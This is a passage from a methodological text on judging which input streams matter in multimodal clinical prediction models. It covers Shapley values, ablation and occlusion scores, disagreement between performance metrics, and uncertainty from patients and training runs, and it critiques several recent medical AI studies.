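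An average can also misrepresent a single stream. In a heart-sound task from the same study, one of the four recording sites on the chest had a mean Shapley value of −0.222, although its value was positive in 60% of the 88 test cases. A logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a few of them can outweigh many small improvements.

### Eye tracking in Siam-ALS

Rahman, Muzahid and colleagues (2026) report what looks like strong synergy between EEG and gaze in *Siam-ALS*, a model for detecting amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The model receives one second of EEG at a time, along with nine summary measures of gaze, such as average position and speed, all recorded while people typed with their eyes. The researchers trained it on each stream alone and on both together, using four-fold cross-validation with each person's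 recordings kept in one fold.

| Streams | AUROC | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | 0.984 ± 0.003 | 94.3 |
| Eye tracking | 0.493 ± 0.005 | 49.3 |
| Both | 0.9985 ± 0.0001 | 98.7 |

Eye tracking alone performs at chance, yet adding it to EEG raises AUROC by 0.014 and accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Its Shapley value is about 0.004. The study suggests that the model uses interactions between brain activity and eye movement. This is possible, since eye movements cause interference in EEG, as in the example above, but there are other explanations.

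One possible explanation for the gain is chance. The dataset has 170 people without ALS and only six with it, so each test fold contains one or two ALS patients. The gain is more than four times the standard deviation of the EEG-only score across folds, but this is weak reassurance with so few patients. The 30,560 one-second windows make the sample look much larger than it is.

The score also depends on how the study splits those six patients. When it held out one patient at a time, the full model's AUROC averaged 0.983 (range 0.954 to 0.996), compared with 0.998 under the four-fold split. A gap is unsurprising because the two procedures form their test sets differently, but this one is about as large as the gain attributed to eye tracking. The study reports this stricter test only for the full model, so the results can't show whether eye tracking helped with each patient.

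Added capacity is the more serious alternative explanation. The full model has an extra network that fuses the streams and a separate classifier. A version that joined EEG and eye-tracking representations without these additions scored 0.989, against 0.988 for a basic EEG-only version. The score rose to 0.998 when the researchers added the fusion network and the classifier together, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. On a second dataset without eye tracking, adding the classifier raised AUROC from 0.954 to 0.983.

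EEG also appears to be sufficient in the study's other models. An ordinary convolutional network reached 0.998 with EEG alone, although its accuracy of 97.4% was slightly below that of Siam-ALS. Adding the gaze measures to a support vector machine trained on EEG frequencies raised its AUROC from 0.992 to 0.993.

Synergy is therefore possible, but there is little evidence for it. It could be tested directly by retraining the complete design with each person's EEG paired with someone else's eye tracking. If AUROC stayed near 0.998, the extra network components would explain the gain. If it fell to 0.984, the case for eye tracking would be much stronger, though six patients would still be very few.

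The eye-only model's chance-level result is weak evidence that eye movements contain no information about ALS. Its F1 was 0.13 on balanced classes, which implies that it labelled nearly every window as healthy. The model may have failed to learn from the nine coarse measures it was given.

### Pressure, impedance and patient information

Synergy can involve three streams. In *Multimodal Graph-based Classification of Esophageal Motility Disorders*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied swallowing disorders using about 1,800 swallows from 104 patients. A catheter in the oesophagus recorded two of the streams, manometry (pressure along its length) and impedance (an electrical measurement that tracks the swallowed material). The third was patient information such as age, symptoms and medication. The model classified each swallow in three ways, by the pattern of the muscular wave, the type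 of contraction and the pressure. They retrained it on different combinations of streams and reported F1 as a percentage, averaged over the classes and weighted by class size.

| Streams | Wave pattern | Contraction | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 74.98 | 83.05 | 88.47 |
| Manometry and impedance | 71.52 | 79.68 | 87.08 |
| Manometry and patient information | 71.95 | 79.81 | 86.31 |
| Impedance and patient information | 57.12 | 68.63 | 72.37 |
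| Manometry | 74.73 | 81.23 | 86.74 |
| Impedance | 54.75 | 65.92 | 73.17 |

Manometry is clearly the most important stream by any score that can be computed from the table, but the other two are harder to judge. For wave pattern, leaving out patient information lowers performance by 3.5 points and leaving out impedance lowers it by 3.0, which suggests that both are useful, but leaving out both lowers it by only 0.25. For wave pattern and contraction, all three streams together do best, but manometry alone beats manometry plus either other stream. For pressure, manometry with impedance does slightly better than manometry alone.

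Geiger and colleagues suggest that impedance and patient information might each be misleading without the other, or that the model needs a better way of combining them. Noise is at least as plausible an explanation, because the standard deviations across the five folds for the wave pattern ranged from 3.5 to 7.7 points among the four combinations that include manometry. The similar result for contraction adds less support than it seems to, because one network produces all three classifications from the same training run.

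The study found a significant overall effect of the choice of streams, but no significant difference between any two combinations. The pairwise result is little evidence for or against a difference, because the study used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test with only five folds. The two-sided p-value then can't fall below 0.0625, even if one combination performs better in every fold.

A reader also cannot calculate Shapley values from these results, because the study tested only six of the seven possible combinations of its three streams. It did not test patient information by itself.

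### Scoring changes in the output

All the scores so far measure performance. A researcher can instead measure changes in the model's output, as Tang and colleagues did by counting changed predictions. In *What are You Looking at?*, Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025) developed such a measure based on occlusion, which means covering parts of the input.

Their procedure divides each stream into parts: patches of an image, words of a report, or entries in a table of patient details. It covers one part, usually with an average value, runs the trained model again and records the absolute change in every output. It adds up these changes over all parts of the stream and averages them over patients. If the result for stream i is dᵢ, the stream's contribution is:

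mᵢ = dᵢ / (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

The contributions always sum to 1. Gapp and colleagues applied the measure to three medical datasets. The first pairs chest X-rays with written reports from 3,677 patients, and the second pairs 16,266 photographs of the retina with patient details. In both, the model has to identify diseases. The third pairs tumour outlines from CT scans with details of 444 patients with head and neck cancer, and the model has to predict the time until relapse. The table gives the image's share first and the share of the report or patient details second.

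| Image network + other network | Chest X-ray | Retina | Head and neck cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet + language model | 0.18 : 0.82 | – | – |
| Vision transformer + language model | 0.13 : 0.87 | – | – |
| ResNet + simple network | 0.59 : 0.41 | 0.92 : 0.08 | 0.65 : 0.35 |
| Vision transformer + simple network | 0.02 : 0.98 | 0.67 : 0.33 | 0.00 : 1.00 |

When a model with several inputs relies almost entirely on one of them, researchers call it unimodal collapse. Gapp and colleagues identify two cases, both with the vision transformer (a common design for processing images) and the simple network. The chest X-ray model made almost no use of the image, and the cancer model made no use of it at all.

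A model can collapse even when the stream it ignores is informative. For the cancer task, Gapp and colleagues also trained models on single streams and measured the concordance index, roughly the probability of putting two patients in the right order. The collapsed model scored 0.605, while a vision transformer trained on the images alone scored 0.678, so the images contained useful information that the combined model had failed to learn. For the chest X-rays, depending mostly on the report was more reasonable, since models trained on reports alone had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.63 to 0.68 for models trained on images alone.

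The contribution shares also depend on the size of the parts. For the chest X-ray model with ResNet and the simple network, the image's share was 0.59 and the report's was 0.41 when the procedure used 196 small image patches and covered the report word by word. With 16 parts for each stream, the same model and patients gave 0.24 for the image and 0.76 for the report. One reason is that the measure adds absolute changes, so small changes in opposite directions add up, whereas they would cancel out if the whole image were removed at once. Gapp and colleagues warn that fine occlusion tends to overstate the image's contribution, and they list the choice of mask size as a limitation.

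The measure is evidence of how much the model's output relies on each stream, not of whether the stream helps, so a stream that pushes predictions in the wrong direction counts as a large contributor. Because the shares must sum to 1, a model that barely responds to either stream can have the same split as one that depends heavily on both. A researcher should therefore report the raw changes along with the shares. The measure can also miss redundancy because it covers parts of only one stream at a time. If either of two streams is enough to trigger the same output, covering one may change nothing.

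### Objections to Shapley values, and replies

Shapley values have become the standard way to score overlapping inputs, largely because of their four properties. Critics accept the mathematics but doubt that a fair division of credit measures importance well.

Part of the dispute is about credit for inputs the model doesn't use. Suppose the model trained on the two identical streams from the previous section, A and B, puts all its weight on B. If v(S) comes from retraining, A and B still get equal Shapley values, because either would work equally well in a new model. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider this misleading, since an input can get credit merely for being correlated with one that matters. Defenders see it as a strength. Williamson and Feng, whom Verdinelli and Wasserman quote, point out that two interchangeable predictors both get leave-one-out scores of zero but equal, positive Shapley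 values.

Both sides have a point, but about different claims. A deserves credit under the information claim, because it carries information about the condition, but none under the reliance claim. Computing v(S) by shuffling streams in the finished model would give A a score of zero, but would bring back the problem of unrealistic inputs. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call this choice a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

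They also show that the scores depend on what counts as a separate input. Suppose the clinic in the worked example adds an exact copy of the transcript as a fourth stream. No combination predicts better than before, but the text's total score rises from 0.17 to 0.21, with 0.106 for each copy. Voice falls from 0.14 to 0.10, and eye movement stays at 0.04. Liao and colleagues' social robot, which uses two embeddings of each transcript, is a similar case. One proposed remedy averages only over orders that put known causes before their effects, so that a copy is always added after its original and scores zero. This requires causal knowledge that researchers often lack. A simpler precaution is to define the streams before computing any scores, preferably as units that the clinic could add or drop.

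Verdinelli and Wasserman also ask why a score should depend on combinations that predict poorly and that nobody would use. In the worked example, 0.09 of voice's score of 0.14 comes from its gain over having no data. The objection is weaker in a clinic where sensors often fail, because the smaller combinations do occur there. Even so, the standard weights treat every order of adding the streams as equally likely, which probably doesn't match how often each sensor fails.

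They prefer to divide the leave-one-out score by the part of the input's variance that the other inputs can't predict. In a linear model this gives β², the square of the input's weight, which removes the effect of correlation. The result is undefined for an exact duplicate, because the numerator and denominator are both zero. They also object that Shapley values can require thousands of refitted models when there are many features. This matters for SHAP, which applies the same averaging to single features, but much less for a model with three or four streams.

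*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a more radical criticism, based on logic. It proves that exact Shapley values can give credit to a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction and zero to one that is relevant. A feature counts as relevant if its value belongs to some set of feature values that guarantees the prediction but would no longer do so if any value were removed. One reply is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things, but *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that a feature can be crucial to a prediction and still score zero, which contradicts how people use the scores.

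The proofs concern individual predictions by specially constructed classifiers, so they don't show how often the problem arises in clinical models. They do rule out the common inference that a stream with a score of zero has no effect. A stream that never changes performance must score zero, but a stream can also score zero when it has large effects in different combinations that cancel out.

Verdinelli and Wasserman's complaint that Shapley values lack a clear meaning is harder to answer. A leave-one-out score of 0.05 is the AUROC lost by dropping the stream, but a Shapley value of 0.17 doesn't correspond to any single experiment. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) adds uncertainty intervals to Shapley values, but these don't clarify what the values mean. A study with only a few streams can avoid much of the problem by publishing the performance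 of every combination. Three streams require only eight numbers, including the baseline, from which readers can calculate whichever score fits their decision.

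## Checking whether the ranking holds across performance metrics

The worked example in the previous section scored every combination of streams by AUROC. Scoring the same models on the same test patients by recall or log loss could have produced a different ranking. When metrics disagree, researchers can usually find a specific cause.

### Why metrics disagree

Suppose the clinic tests its full depression model and two ablated versions on 100 patients, 50 of whom are depressed. The full model gives half the patients a 0.8 probability of depression and the other half 0.2. These probabilities are well calibrated because they match the actual rates of depression, which are 80% in the first group and 20% in the second.

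Without the heart data, the model still separates the same two groups, but it halves every probability, from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1. Without the voice data, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, which are still well calibrated but separate the patients less well.

| Metric | Full model | Without heart data | Without voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy, flagging above 0.5 | 80% | 50% | 70% |
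| Accuracy, flagging above 0.35 | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the patients, so removing the voice data lowers it but removing the heart data doesn't. Accuracy also depends on the threshold. At 0.5, removing the heart data lowers accuracy three times as much as removing the voice data, because the model no longer flags anyone. At 0.35, removing the heart data doesn't lower accuracy. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. It needs no threshold, but it is affected when removing the heart data halves the probabilities, and by this metric the heart data matter most.

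Doubling the probabilities from the model without heart data would undo the whole loss in the heart column, but no similar adjustment would help the model without voice data. So if a threshold metric falls while AUROC stays the same, it is worth recalibrating the ablated model on validation data and testing it again. Masking is more likely than retraining to shift the probabilities this way, since a retrained model fits its probabilities to the streams it has.

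Recalibration can also make some metrics worse. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 metrics on ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. Its AUROC of 0.91 did not reflect this underestimate, and would have been the same if the model had divided every probability by 100. Recalibration improved log loss, but at the usual 10% threshold for advanced surgery it raised sensitivity, lowered specificity, and made accuracy and F1 worse. Accuracy weights an unnecessary operation and a missed cancer equally, whereas a 10% threshold implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad.

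AUPRC has a different complication because precision depends on how common the condition is. A model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a precision of 80% if half the patients are ill, but only 31% if one in ten is. An AUPRC from a specialist clinic therefore isn't comparable with one from general practice.

Even on a single dataset, AUPRC and AUROC can rank streams differently. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out why. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen patient who has the condition, and let FPR(t) be the share of people without the condition who score above t. Then:

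AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − P(no condition) × average of [FPR(t) / P(score above t)]

Few patients score near the top, so the division makes false positives there count for more.

Suppose two of ten patients are depressed. Without voice data, the model ranks one healthy patient above both of them. Without eye movement data, it ranks one depressed patient first, then two healthy patients, then the other depressed patient. There are 16 ways to pair a depressed patient with a healthy one, and each model puts two of these pairs in the wrong order, so both have an AUROC of 0.875. But average precision, the usual estimate of AUPRC, is 0.58 without voice data and 0.75 without eye movement data.

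By AUPRC, the voice is the more important stream. That ranking suits a clinic with one free appointment, because without the voice the appointment would go to a healthy person. For a clinic that has to find both depressed patients, eye movement is more important, because the clinic would have to see the top four people without it but only the top three without the voice.

### Text in a stroke study: worst AUC, best recall

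*Vision-Core Guided Contrastive Learning for Balanced Multi-modal Prognosis Prediction of Stroke* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a complete reversal of the ranking. Its model predicts the outcome of ischaemic stroke, in which a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain, from MRI scans, a table of clinical details, and text that a language model wrote from the scans. The data come from 729 patients at two hospitals in Shanghai. For the ablation, the researchers replaced the removed inputs with zeros. The results are percentages, averaged over four random seeds.

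| Stream used | AUC | F1 | Recall | Precision | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 49.5 | 45.9 | 83.2 | 31.9 | 18.5 |
| Images | 67.1 | 55.3 | 67.9 | 50.1 | 65.5 |
| Tabular data | 77.6 | 61.9 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 79.8 |

AUC here is AUROC on a percentage scale. Text is the worst stream by every metric except recall, where it is the best.

This is because the text model labels most patients positive. The percentages fit a test set with 46 positive and 100 negative cases. On average, the text model labelled 38 of the 46 and 82 of the 100 as positive, about the same rate in both groups. Its precision of 31.9% is roughly the share of positive cases in the data, which is what picking patients at random would give. Labelling every patient positive would give a higher recall (100%) and a higher F1 (48%).

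Chen and colleagues recognise that the text model over-predicts the positive class. A reader also has to check which class is positive. In this study it is a good prognosis, so recall is the share of patients with a good prognosis whom the model identifies. Classing a high-risk patient as low-risk is the dangerous mistake, and it lowers specificity, not recall. Chen and colleagues credit their full model's higher F1 with reducing the risk of this mistake. But specificity is the measure of that risk, and XGBoost, a simpler method, had higher specificity than the full model (93.1% against 87.5%).

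### Comparing rankings with Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau expresses the agreement between two rankings as one number. For every pair of streams, the researcher checks whether both metrics put the two in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order, D pairs are in opposite orders, and there are n streams, then:

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed rankings. The three stroke streams form three pairs. AUC and recall rank every pair in opposite order, so τ = (0 − 3)/3 = −1, while AUC and precision rank every pair in the same order, so τ = 1.

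The leave-one-out scores from the same study fall in between. These are the losses in percentage points when one stream is missing from the full model:

| Stream left out | Loss in AUC | Loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular data | 7.2 | 12.7 |
| Images | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Text | 1.1 | 6.1 |

Both metrics put tabular data first, but images and text change places, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

Tau makes the agreement look poorer than it is because it ignores the size of the differences. Images and text are 0.6 points apart by AUC and 2.0 by F1, and both gaps are smaller than the larger of the standard deviations involved. The F1 gap also depends on which outcome counts as positive. If poor prognosis were the positive class, the average results imply F1 losses of about 3.8 points for text and 3.7 for images. The metrics agree that the tabular data matter most, which the results show clearly.

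A high tau can also mislead when there are few streams, because two random rankings of three streams are identical one time in six. Studies should therefore always report the losses alongside the tau.

### Procedures and outputs in intensive care

The disagreement is larger and more informative in an intensive care model. In *DT-ICU*, Guo (2026) trained a network to predict death from eight streams of hospital records. The data cover 94,458 intensive care stays, about 8% of which ended in death. Guo then set each stream to zero in the trained model. The table omits bedside measurements, event dates and diagnoses because masking any of these changed no metric by more than 0.01.

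| Stream masked | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Procedures, such as ventilation | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Outputs, such as urine | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Medications | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Ingredients of fluids and nutrition | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Demographics and admission details | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

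Masking procedures lowers recall by 0.30 and leaves precision unchanged. Masking outputs lowers precision by 0.18 and slightly raises recall.

The order of these five streams by loss of precision is outputs, ingredients, demographics, procedures, medications. The order by loss of recall is procedures, medications, demographics, ingredients, outputs. Only one of the ten pairs, procedures and medications, is in the same order both times, so τ = (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. For all eight streams, τ is −0.57, calculated with a version that adjusts for ties.

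For every 100 patients who die, the full model flags 90 of them and gives about 55 false alarms. Without outputs, it flags 93 and gives about 118 false alarms. Without procedures, it flags 60 and gives about 37 false alarms.

Guo concludes that outputs help the model avoid false alarms and procedures help it find the patients who will die. The numbers fit that description, but some of the effect may come from masking with zeros. Zeros in the procedures stream may resemble the record of a patient who needed no ventilator, which would lower the predicted risk. In the outputs stream, they may resemble the record of a patient who produces no urine, a sign of kidney failure, which would raise it.

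The results for outputs fit this explanation well. AUROC is unchanged to two decimals, while recall rises and precision falls, as they would if the predicted risks had risen but the order of patients had stayed nearly the same. Masking outputs and ingredients together lowers precision from 0.62 to 0.34 but AUROC by only 0.01, and recalibration might restore much of the lost precision. Masking procedures, however, also lowers AUPRC by 0.19, which a shift in the probabilities alone can't do.

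Guo also masked all 28 pairs of streams. AUROC fell by at most 0.01 for the 21 pairs without procedures, and by 0.03 to 0.07 for the seven that included them. AUROC alone would have suggested that one stream was important and the other seven hardly mattered, and it would not have shown the doubling of false alarms.

### When several metrics agree

The metrics all come from the same predictions for the same patients, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation of a ranking than authors often suggest. Balanced accuracy and the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), for example, always produce the same ranking, because both depend only on the sum of sensitivity and specificity.

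AUROC and AUPRC often move together in practice, although they can differ, as the example with ten patients showed. Across Guo's 28 pairs, the changes in AUROC and AUPRC had a correlation of 0.975. The seven pairs that include procedures probably account for most of this correlation, since AUROC hardly varied among the others. Given the AUPRC results, the AUROC results add very little evidence about which streams matter.

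Lee and colleagues' study of alcohol craving has the same problem in a less obvious form. Among the measurements they added to the smartphone surveys, heart rate variability had the best average on all four metrics, including accuracy. The table gives means and standard deviations over the 100 training runs.

| Metric | Surveys + heart rate variability | Surveys + EEG | Surveys + questionnaires |
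|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.50 ± 0.02 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.46 ± 0.04 | 0.45 ± 0.03 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.34 ± 0.04 | 0.33 ± 0.05 | 0.33 ± 0.04 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.76 ± 0.06 | 0.80 ± 0.04 |

Heart rate ranks first on all four metrics, but its lead over EEG is 0.01 to 0.03, which on every metric is smaller than the spread between runs. If the runs vary independently and roughly normally, a single EEG model would beat a single heart-rate model 34% to 44% of the time, depending on the metric.

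Any flaw in the study design would also affect all four metrics. Lee and colleagues trained the model on each of the 60 participants' earlier days and tested it on the same people's last five days. Each person's baseline measurements stay constant, so the model could use them partly to recognise the person and predict their usual level of craving. This is acceptable in an app that already has data on its users. However, heart rate variability might then rank first on all four metrics because it distinguishes these 60 people well, not because it reveals anything about craving.

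Agreement between metrics is more informative when they could easily have differed. AUROC and a calibration plot are a good combination because a model can still rank patients the same way while its probabilities become wrong. If removing a modality leaves both intact, the model's ranking of patients and its probabilities didn't depend much on that modality. Even this is no evidence that the result would hold for other patients.

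### Keeping audio when accuracy rises without it

Researchers sometimes keep a stream even though the model is more accurate without it. In *Tri-Modal Severity Fused Diagnosis across Depression and Post-traumatic Stress Disorders*, Cenacchi, Richards and Cao (2025) used text, audio and facial data from recorded interviews to classify 405 participants into five levels of depression and three of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They tested the model with five-fold cross-validation.

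| Streams | Accuracy, depression | Accuracy, PTSD |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.852 | 0.854 |
| Without audio | 0.858 | 0.854 |
| Without face | 0.848 | 0.859 |
| Without text | 0.830 | 0.819 |

Dropping audio raises accuracy for depression by 0.006, or about two more participants classified correctly. Cenacchi and colleagues reasonably treat this as noise and call audio and face neutral for accuracy. They keep both streams, saying they improve net benefit, make predictions more stable when a stream is noisy or missing, and help the model detect severe cases.

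These are good reasons in principle, since accuracy measures none of them, but the evidence for them is weak. The net-benefit curves compare the three-stream model with single-stream models, but justifying audio would require a comparison with a model that uses text and face together. The result for severe cases could change with one or two people, because only 15 participants are in the most severe depression class.

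A better argument for audio is that a clinic with an audio model can still make a prediction if speech recognition fails. Audio alone reached an accuracy of 0.828 for depression and 0.822 for PTSD, compared with 0.413 and 0.409 for face alone. Leave-one-out accuracy doesn't measure this benefit, because the transcript is still present when audio is removed.

In this study, whether fusion helps also depends on the metric. For depression, text alone was slightly more accurate than all three streams together (0.862 against 0.852). But when Cenacchi and colleagues converted the predictions to severity scores, the three-stream model had the higher concordance (0.761 against 0.732). Both results could be true because accuracy counts every wrong class equally, while concordance penalises distant errors more than near ones.

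The concordance figures need checking. The face-only model has a concordance of 0.472 for depression but an AUROC of only 0.516, barely better than guessing. According to the paper, both come from the same class probabilities, and it is hard to see how probabilities that barely distinguish the classes could track severity so well. Until someone explains this, the concordance results are weak support for fusion.

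### Choosing the metric from the clinical decision

With six metrics and three or more streams, a researcher can often find a metric that makes a favoured stream look important. The best protection is to choose the main metric before running the ablation. The model's clinical use usually determines which metric is suitable.

| Use of the prediction | Main metric |
|---|---|
| Refer everyone above a certain risk | Net benefit at that risk |
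| Fill a fixed number of appointments | Precision among that number of top-ranked patients |
| Tell patients their risk | Log loss, with a calibration plot |
| Follow severity over time | Mean absolute error or concordance |
| Compare designs with no particular use in mind | AUROC |

The last row follows McDermott and colleagues, who argue that when the consequences of errors are unknown, there is no reason to prioritize correcting one ranking mistake over another. They reject the claim, which they found in 424 papers, that AUPRC is better whenever a condition is rare. In their view, AUPRC suits cases where false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. They prefer AUROC for cancer screening because missed cases have low scores, and AUPRC gives mistakes at low scores the least weight.

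They also prove that, under certain conditions, AUPRC favours improvements in groups where the condition is more common. In a simulation where 5% of one group and 1% of the other had the condition, selecting models by AUPRC mainly helped the first group and, under one procedure, made predictions for the second group worse. The effect was weaker and less consistent in real datasets, where the rates differed less. Still, if depression is much more common in one group of the clinic's patients, selecting by AUPRC could favour a stream that helps mostly that group.

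For referral decisions, Van Calster and colleagues recommend setting the threshold according to the consequences of each kind of error. In the ovarian example, clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, so a study should report net benefit over such a range. Van Calster and colleagues advise against choosing the threshold that maximises the Youden index, because this treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. They also advise against F1, a common choice in ablation tables. It was the only one of the 32 metrics to fail both of their main criteria, because incorrect probabilities can improve a model's F1 and because the metric mixes statistical performance with clinical value without properly weighing the consequences of errors.

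Weighing the harm of false alarms against the benefit of correct flags can settle the disagreement in the intensive-care study. Let w be the harm of one false alarm relative to the benefit of flagging one patient who will die. For every 100 deaths, masking the procedures leads to 30 fewer correct flags but about 18 fewer false alarms, a net loss of 30 − 18w. Masking the outputs leads to three more correct flags but about 63 more false alarms, a net loss of 63w − 3. The two losses are equal when w is about 0.4.

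Procedures are therefore the more important stream if the hospital would accept more than about two and a half false alarms to flag one more patient who will die. If it would accept nine, the losses are 28 for procedures and 4 for outputs. Guo considers a missed death far more harmful than a false alarm, which mainly leads to extra monitoring, and on that view procedures are clearly more important.

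This calculation keeps the study's original threshold. A full analysis would adjust the threshold to each value of w, which requires the individual predictions. The researcher also has to decide beforehand whether the ablated model may have a new threshold. To test what happens when a sensor fails during use, the researcher should keep the old threshold, because nobody will be there to reset it. If the clinic is deciding whether to buy the sensor, the model without it should get its own calibration and threshold, since the clinic would set these before using the model.

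## Checking whether the ranking holds across patients, training runs, models and hospitals

Even on a well-chosen metric, one or two patients can account for the difference between two streams. Readers can sometimes check this by calculating the number of mistakes from the published percentages.

### One false alarm

Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition for Clinical Interviews*, classify people as depressed or not from recorded interviews. In their system, a language model summarises the transcript under the eight symptoms of the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. The system then combines the summary with the sound of the voice and the movement of the face. They built one version with Qwen3 and another with Llama 3.2, and tested each without audio, without video and without either. The first three columns of results are percentages from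 the paper, and the last is the number of false alarms that fits those percentages.

| Version | Streams | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | All | 93.75 | 96.97 | 95.10 | 2 |
| Qwen3 | Without audio | 91.18 | 95.45 | 92.78 | 3 |
| Qwen3 | Without video | 91.18 | 95.45 | 92.78 | 3 |
| Qwen3 | Without both | 88.89 | 93.94 | 90.52 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 | All | 91.18 | 95.45 | 92.78 | 3 |
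| Llama 3.2 | Without audio | 88.89 | 93.94 | 90.52 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 | Without video | 88.89 | 93.94 | 90.52 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 | Without both | 86.84 | 92.42 | 88.33 | 5 |

The test set has 47 people. Two other papers use the same interviews. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) reports 14 depressed people in the test set, and *Multi-Task Learning for Depression Detection in Dialogs* (2022) lists groups of 14 and 33 but seems to have swapped their labels.

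Precision and recall in the table are averages over the two groups. If a model finds all 14 depressed people and wrongly flags k of the other 33, then:

precision = ½ × [14/(14 + k) + 1]

recall = ½ × [1 + (33 − k)/33]

With k = 2, these are 93.75% and 96.97%, exactly as in the first row. The other rows fit in the same way, and no other combination of mistakes on 14 and 33 people gives these recall figures.

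Removing either audio or video therefore adds one false alarm, and removing both adds two. Zheng and colleagues describe these as "consistent degradations" and conclude that voice and face provide complementary cues. The pattern repeats in both versions, but both were tested on the same 47 people, so one or two ambiguous interviews could produce it twice. An earlier version of the study, with a different model, found audio slightly more important than video, while the current one finds them equally important.

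The main methodological claim has the same weakness. The training step that brings the summaries of people with similar symptoms closer together prevents one false alarm with Qwen3 and two with Llama.

The paper describes its results as means over three random seeds. But three runs with two, three and four false alarms would have a mean precision of 91.27%, not 91.18%. Either all three runs made the same number of mistakes in every row, or the figures come from one run. Either way, the table doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.

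Faulty recordings could affect the results as much as removing streams does. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* excludes ten interviews with known problems, such as audio out of step with the transcript. These exclusions and an alignment step reduced the test set from 47 interviews to 45. The effect of removing both audio and video was also equivalent to two interviews.

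A simple test shows how weak the evidence is. It compares the two models using only the patients on whom exactly one of them is right. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that is right on any such patient. With two such patients, and the full model right on both, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (½)² = 0.5. Even if the full model were right on all such patients, there would have to be at least six of them for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

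### Resampling patients and repeating the training

The paired bootstrap extends this idea to any metric. It estimates how much the difference between two models would vary with a different sample of patients:

1. Run both models on the same test patients and keep both predictions for each patient.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size at random, with replacement, so that some patients appear twice and others not at all.
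3. Calculate the difference between the models on that sample.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Suppose the clinic tests its depression screen on 200 patients. The full model classifies 160 correctly and the model without eye tracking 152, a difference of 4 percentage points. Only the full model is right for 14 patients, and only the smaller model is right for 6. The paired bootstrap gives an interval from about −0.5 to 8.5 points for the difference. Resampling the patients separately for each model would give about −4 to 12, because it ignores that the two models tend to be right or wrong on the same patients.

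The paired interval still includes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the clinic would need roughly 490 test patients, assuming the models disagree about as often as they did here. Many ablations in this field use fewer than 100.

With very few disagreements, the bootstrap becomes unreliable. If removing audio from the Qwen3 model changed the result for only one person, about 36% of resamples would leave that person out and show no difference. None would favour the model without audio, because the sample contains no patient whom only that model got right. The interval would run from zero to three extra mistakes, which makes audio look more useful than one patient can justify.

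The bootstrap also takes the trained models as given. A researcher who wants to draw a conclusion about the design, and not just about two finished models, has to repeat the training with several seeds as well. The two sources of uncertainty add up roughly as follows:

variance of the difference = patient variance / number of patients + seed variance / number of seeds

Suppose the patients contribute a standard error of 2.2 points and the difference varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The total standard error is about 2.7 points with one seed, 2.3 with five and 2.2 with 100. Running a few seeds is worth the computing time, as the variation between runs of SIGMA showed, but after that only more patients will noticeably reduce the error.

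### Many comparisons and overlapping folds

In *Estimating presenteeism from repeated smartphone-based multimodal behavioral responses*, Noguchi, Doki and colleagues (2026) tested their data streams more carefully than most researchers do. Presenteeism means going to work while unwell. Employees of a Japanese company recorded short videos about how they felt, and three psychiatrists rated each person's ability to function at work as healthy, moderate or unwell. The analysis used 1,768 clips from 29 people.

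The researchers trained a separate model for each of the seven combinations of text, voice and face. They divided the people into five folds in five different ways, which gave 25 test results per combination. Each row below compares a combination with text alone. The adjusted p-values allow for the number of comparisons.

| Streams | Mean macro-F1 | Difference from text | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
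|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.740 | – | – | – |
| Face and text | 0.735 | −0.005 | 0.165 | 0.494 |
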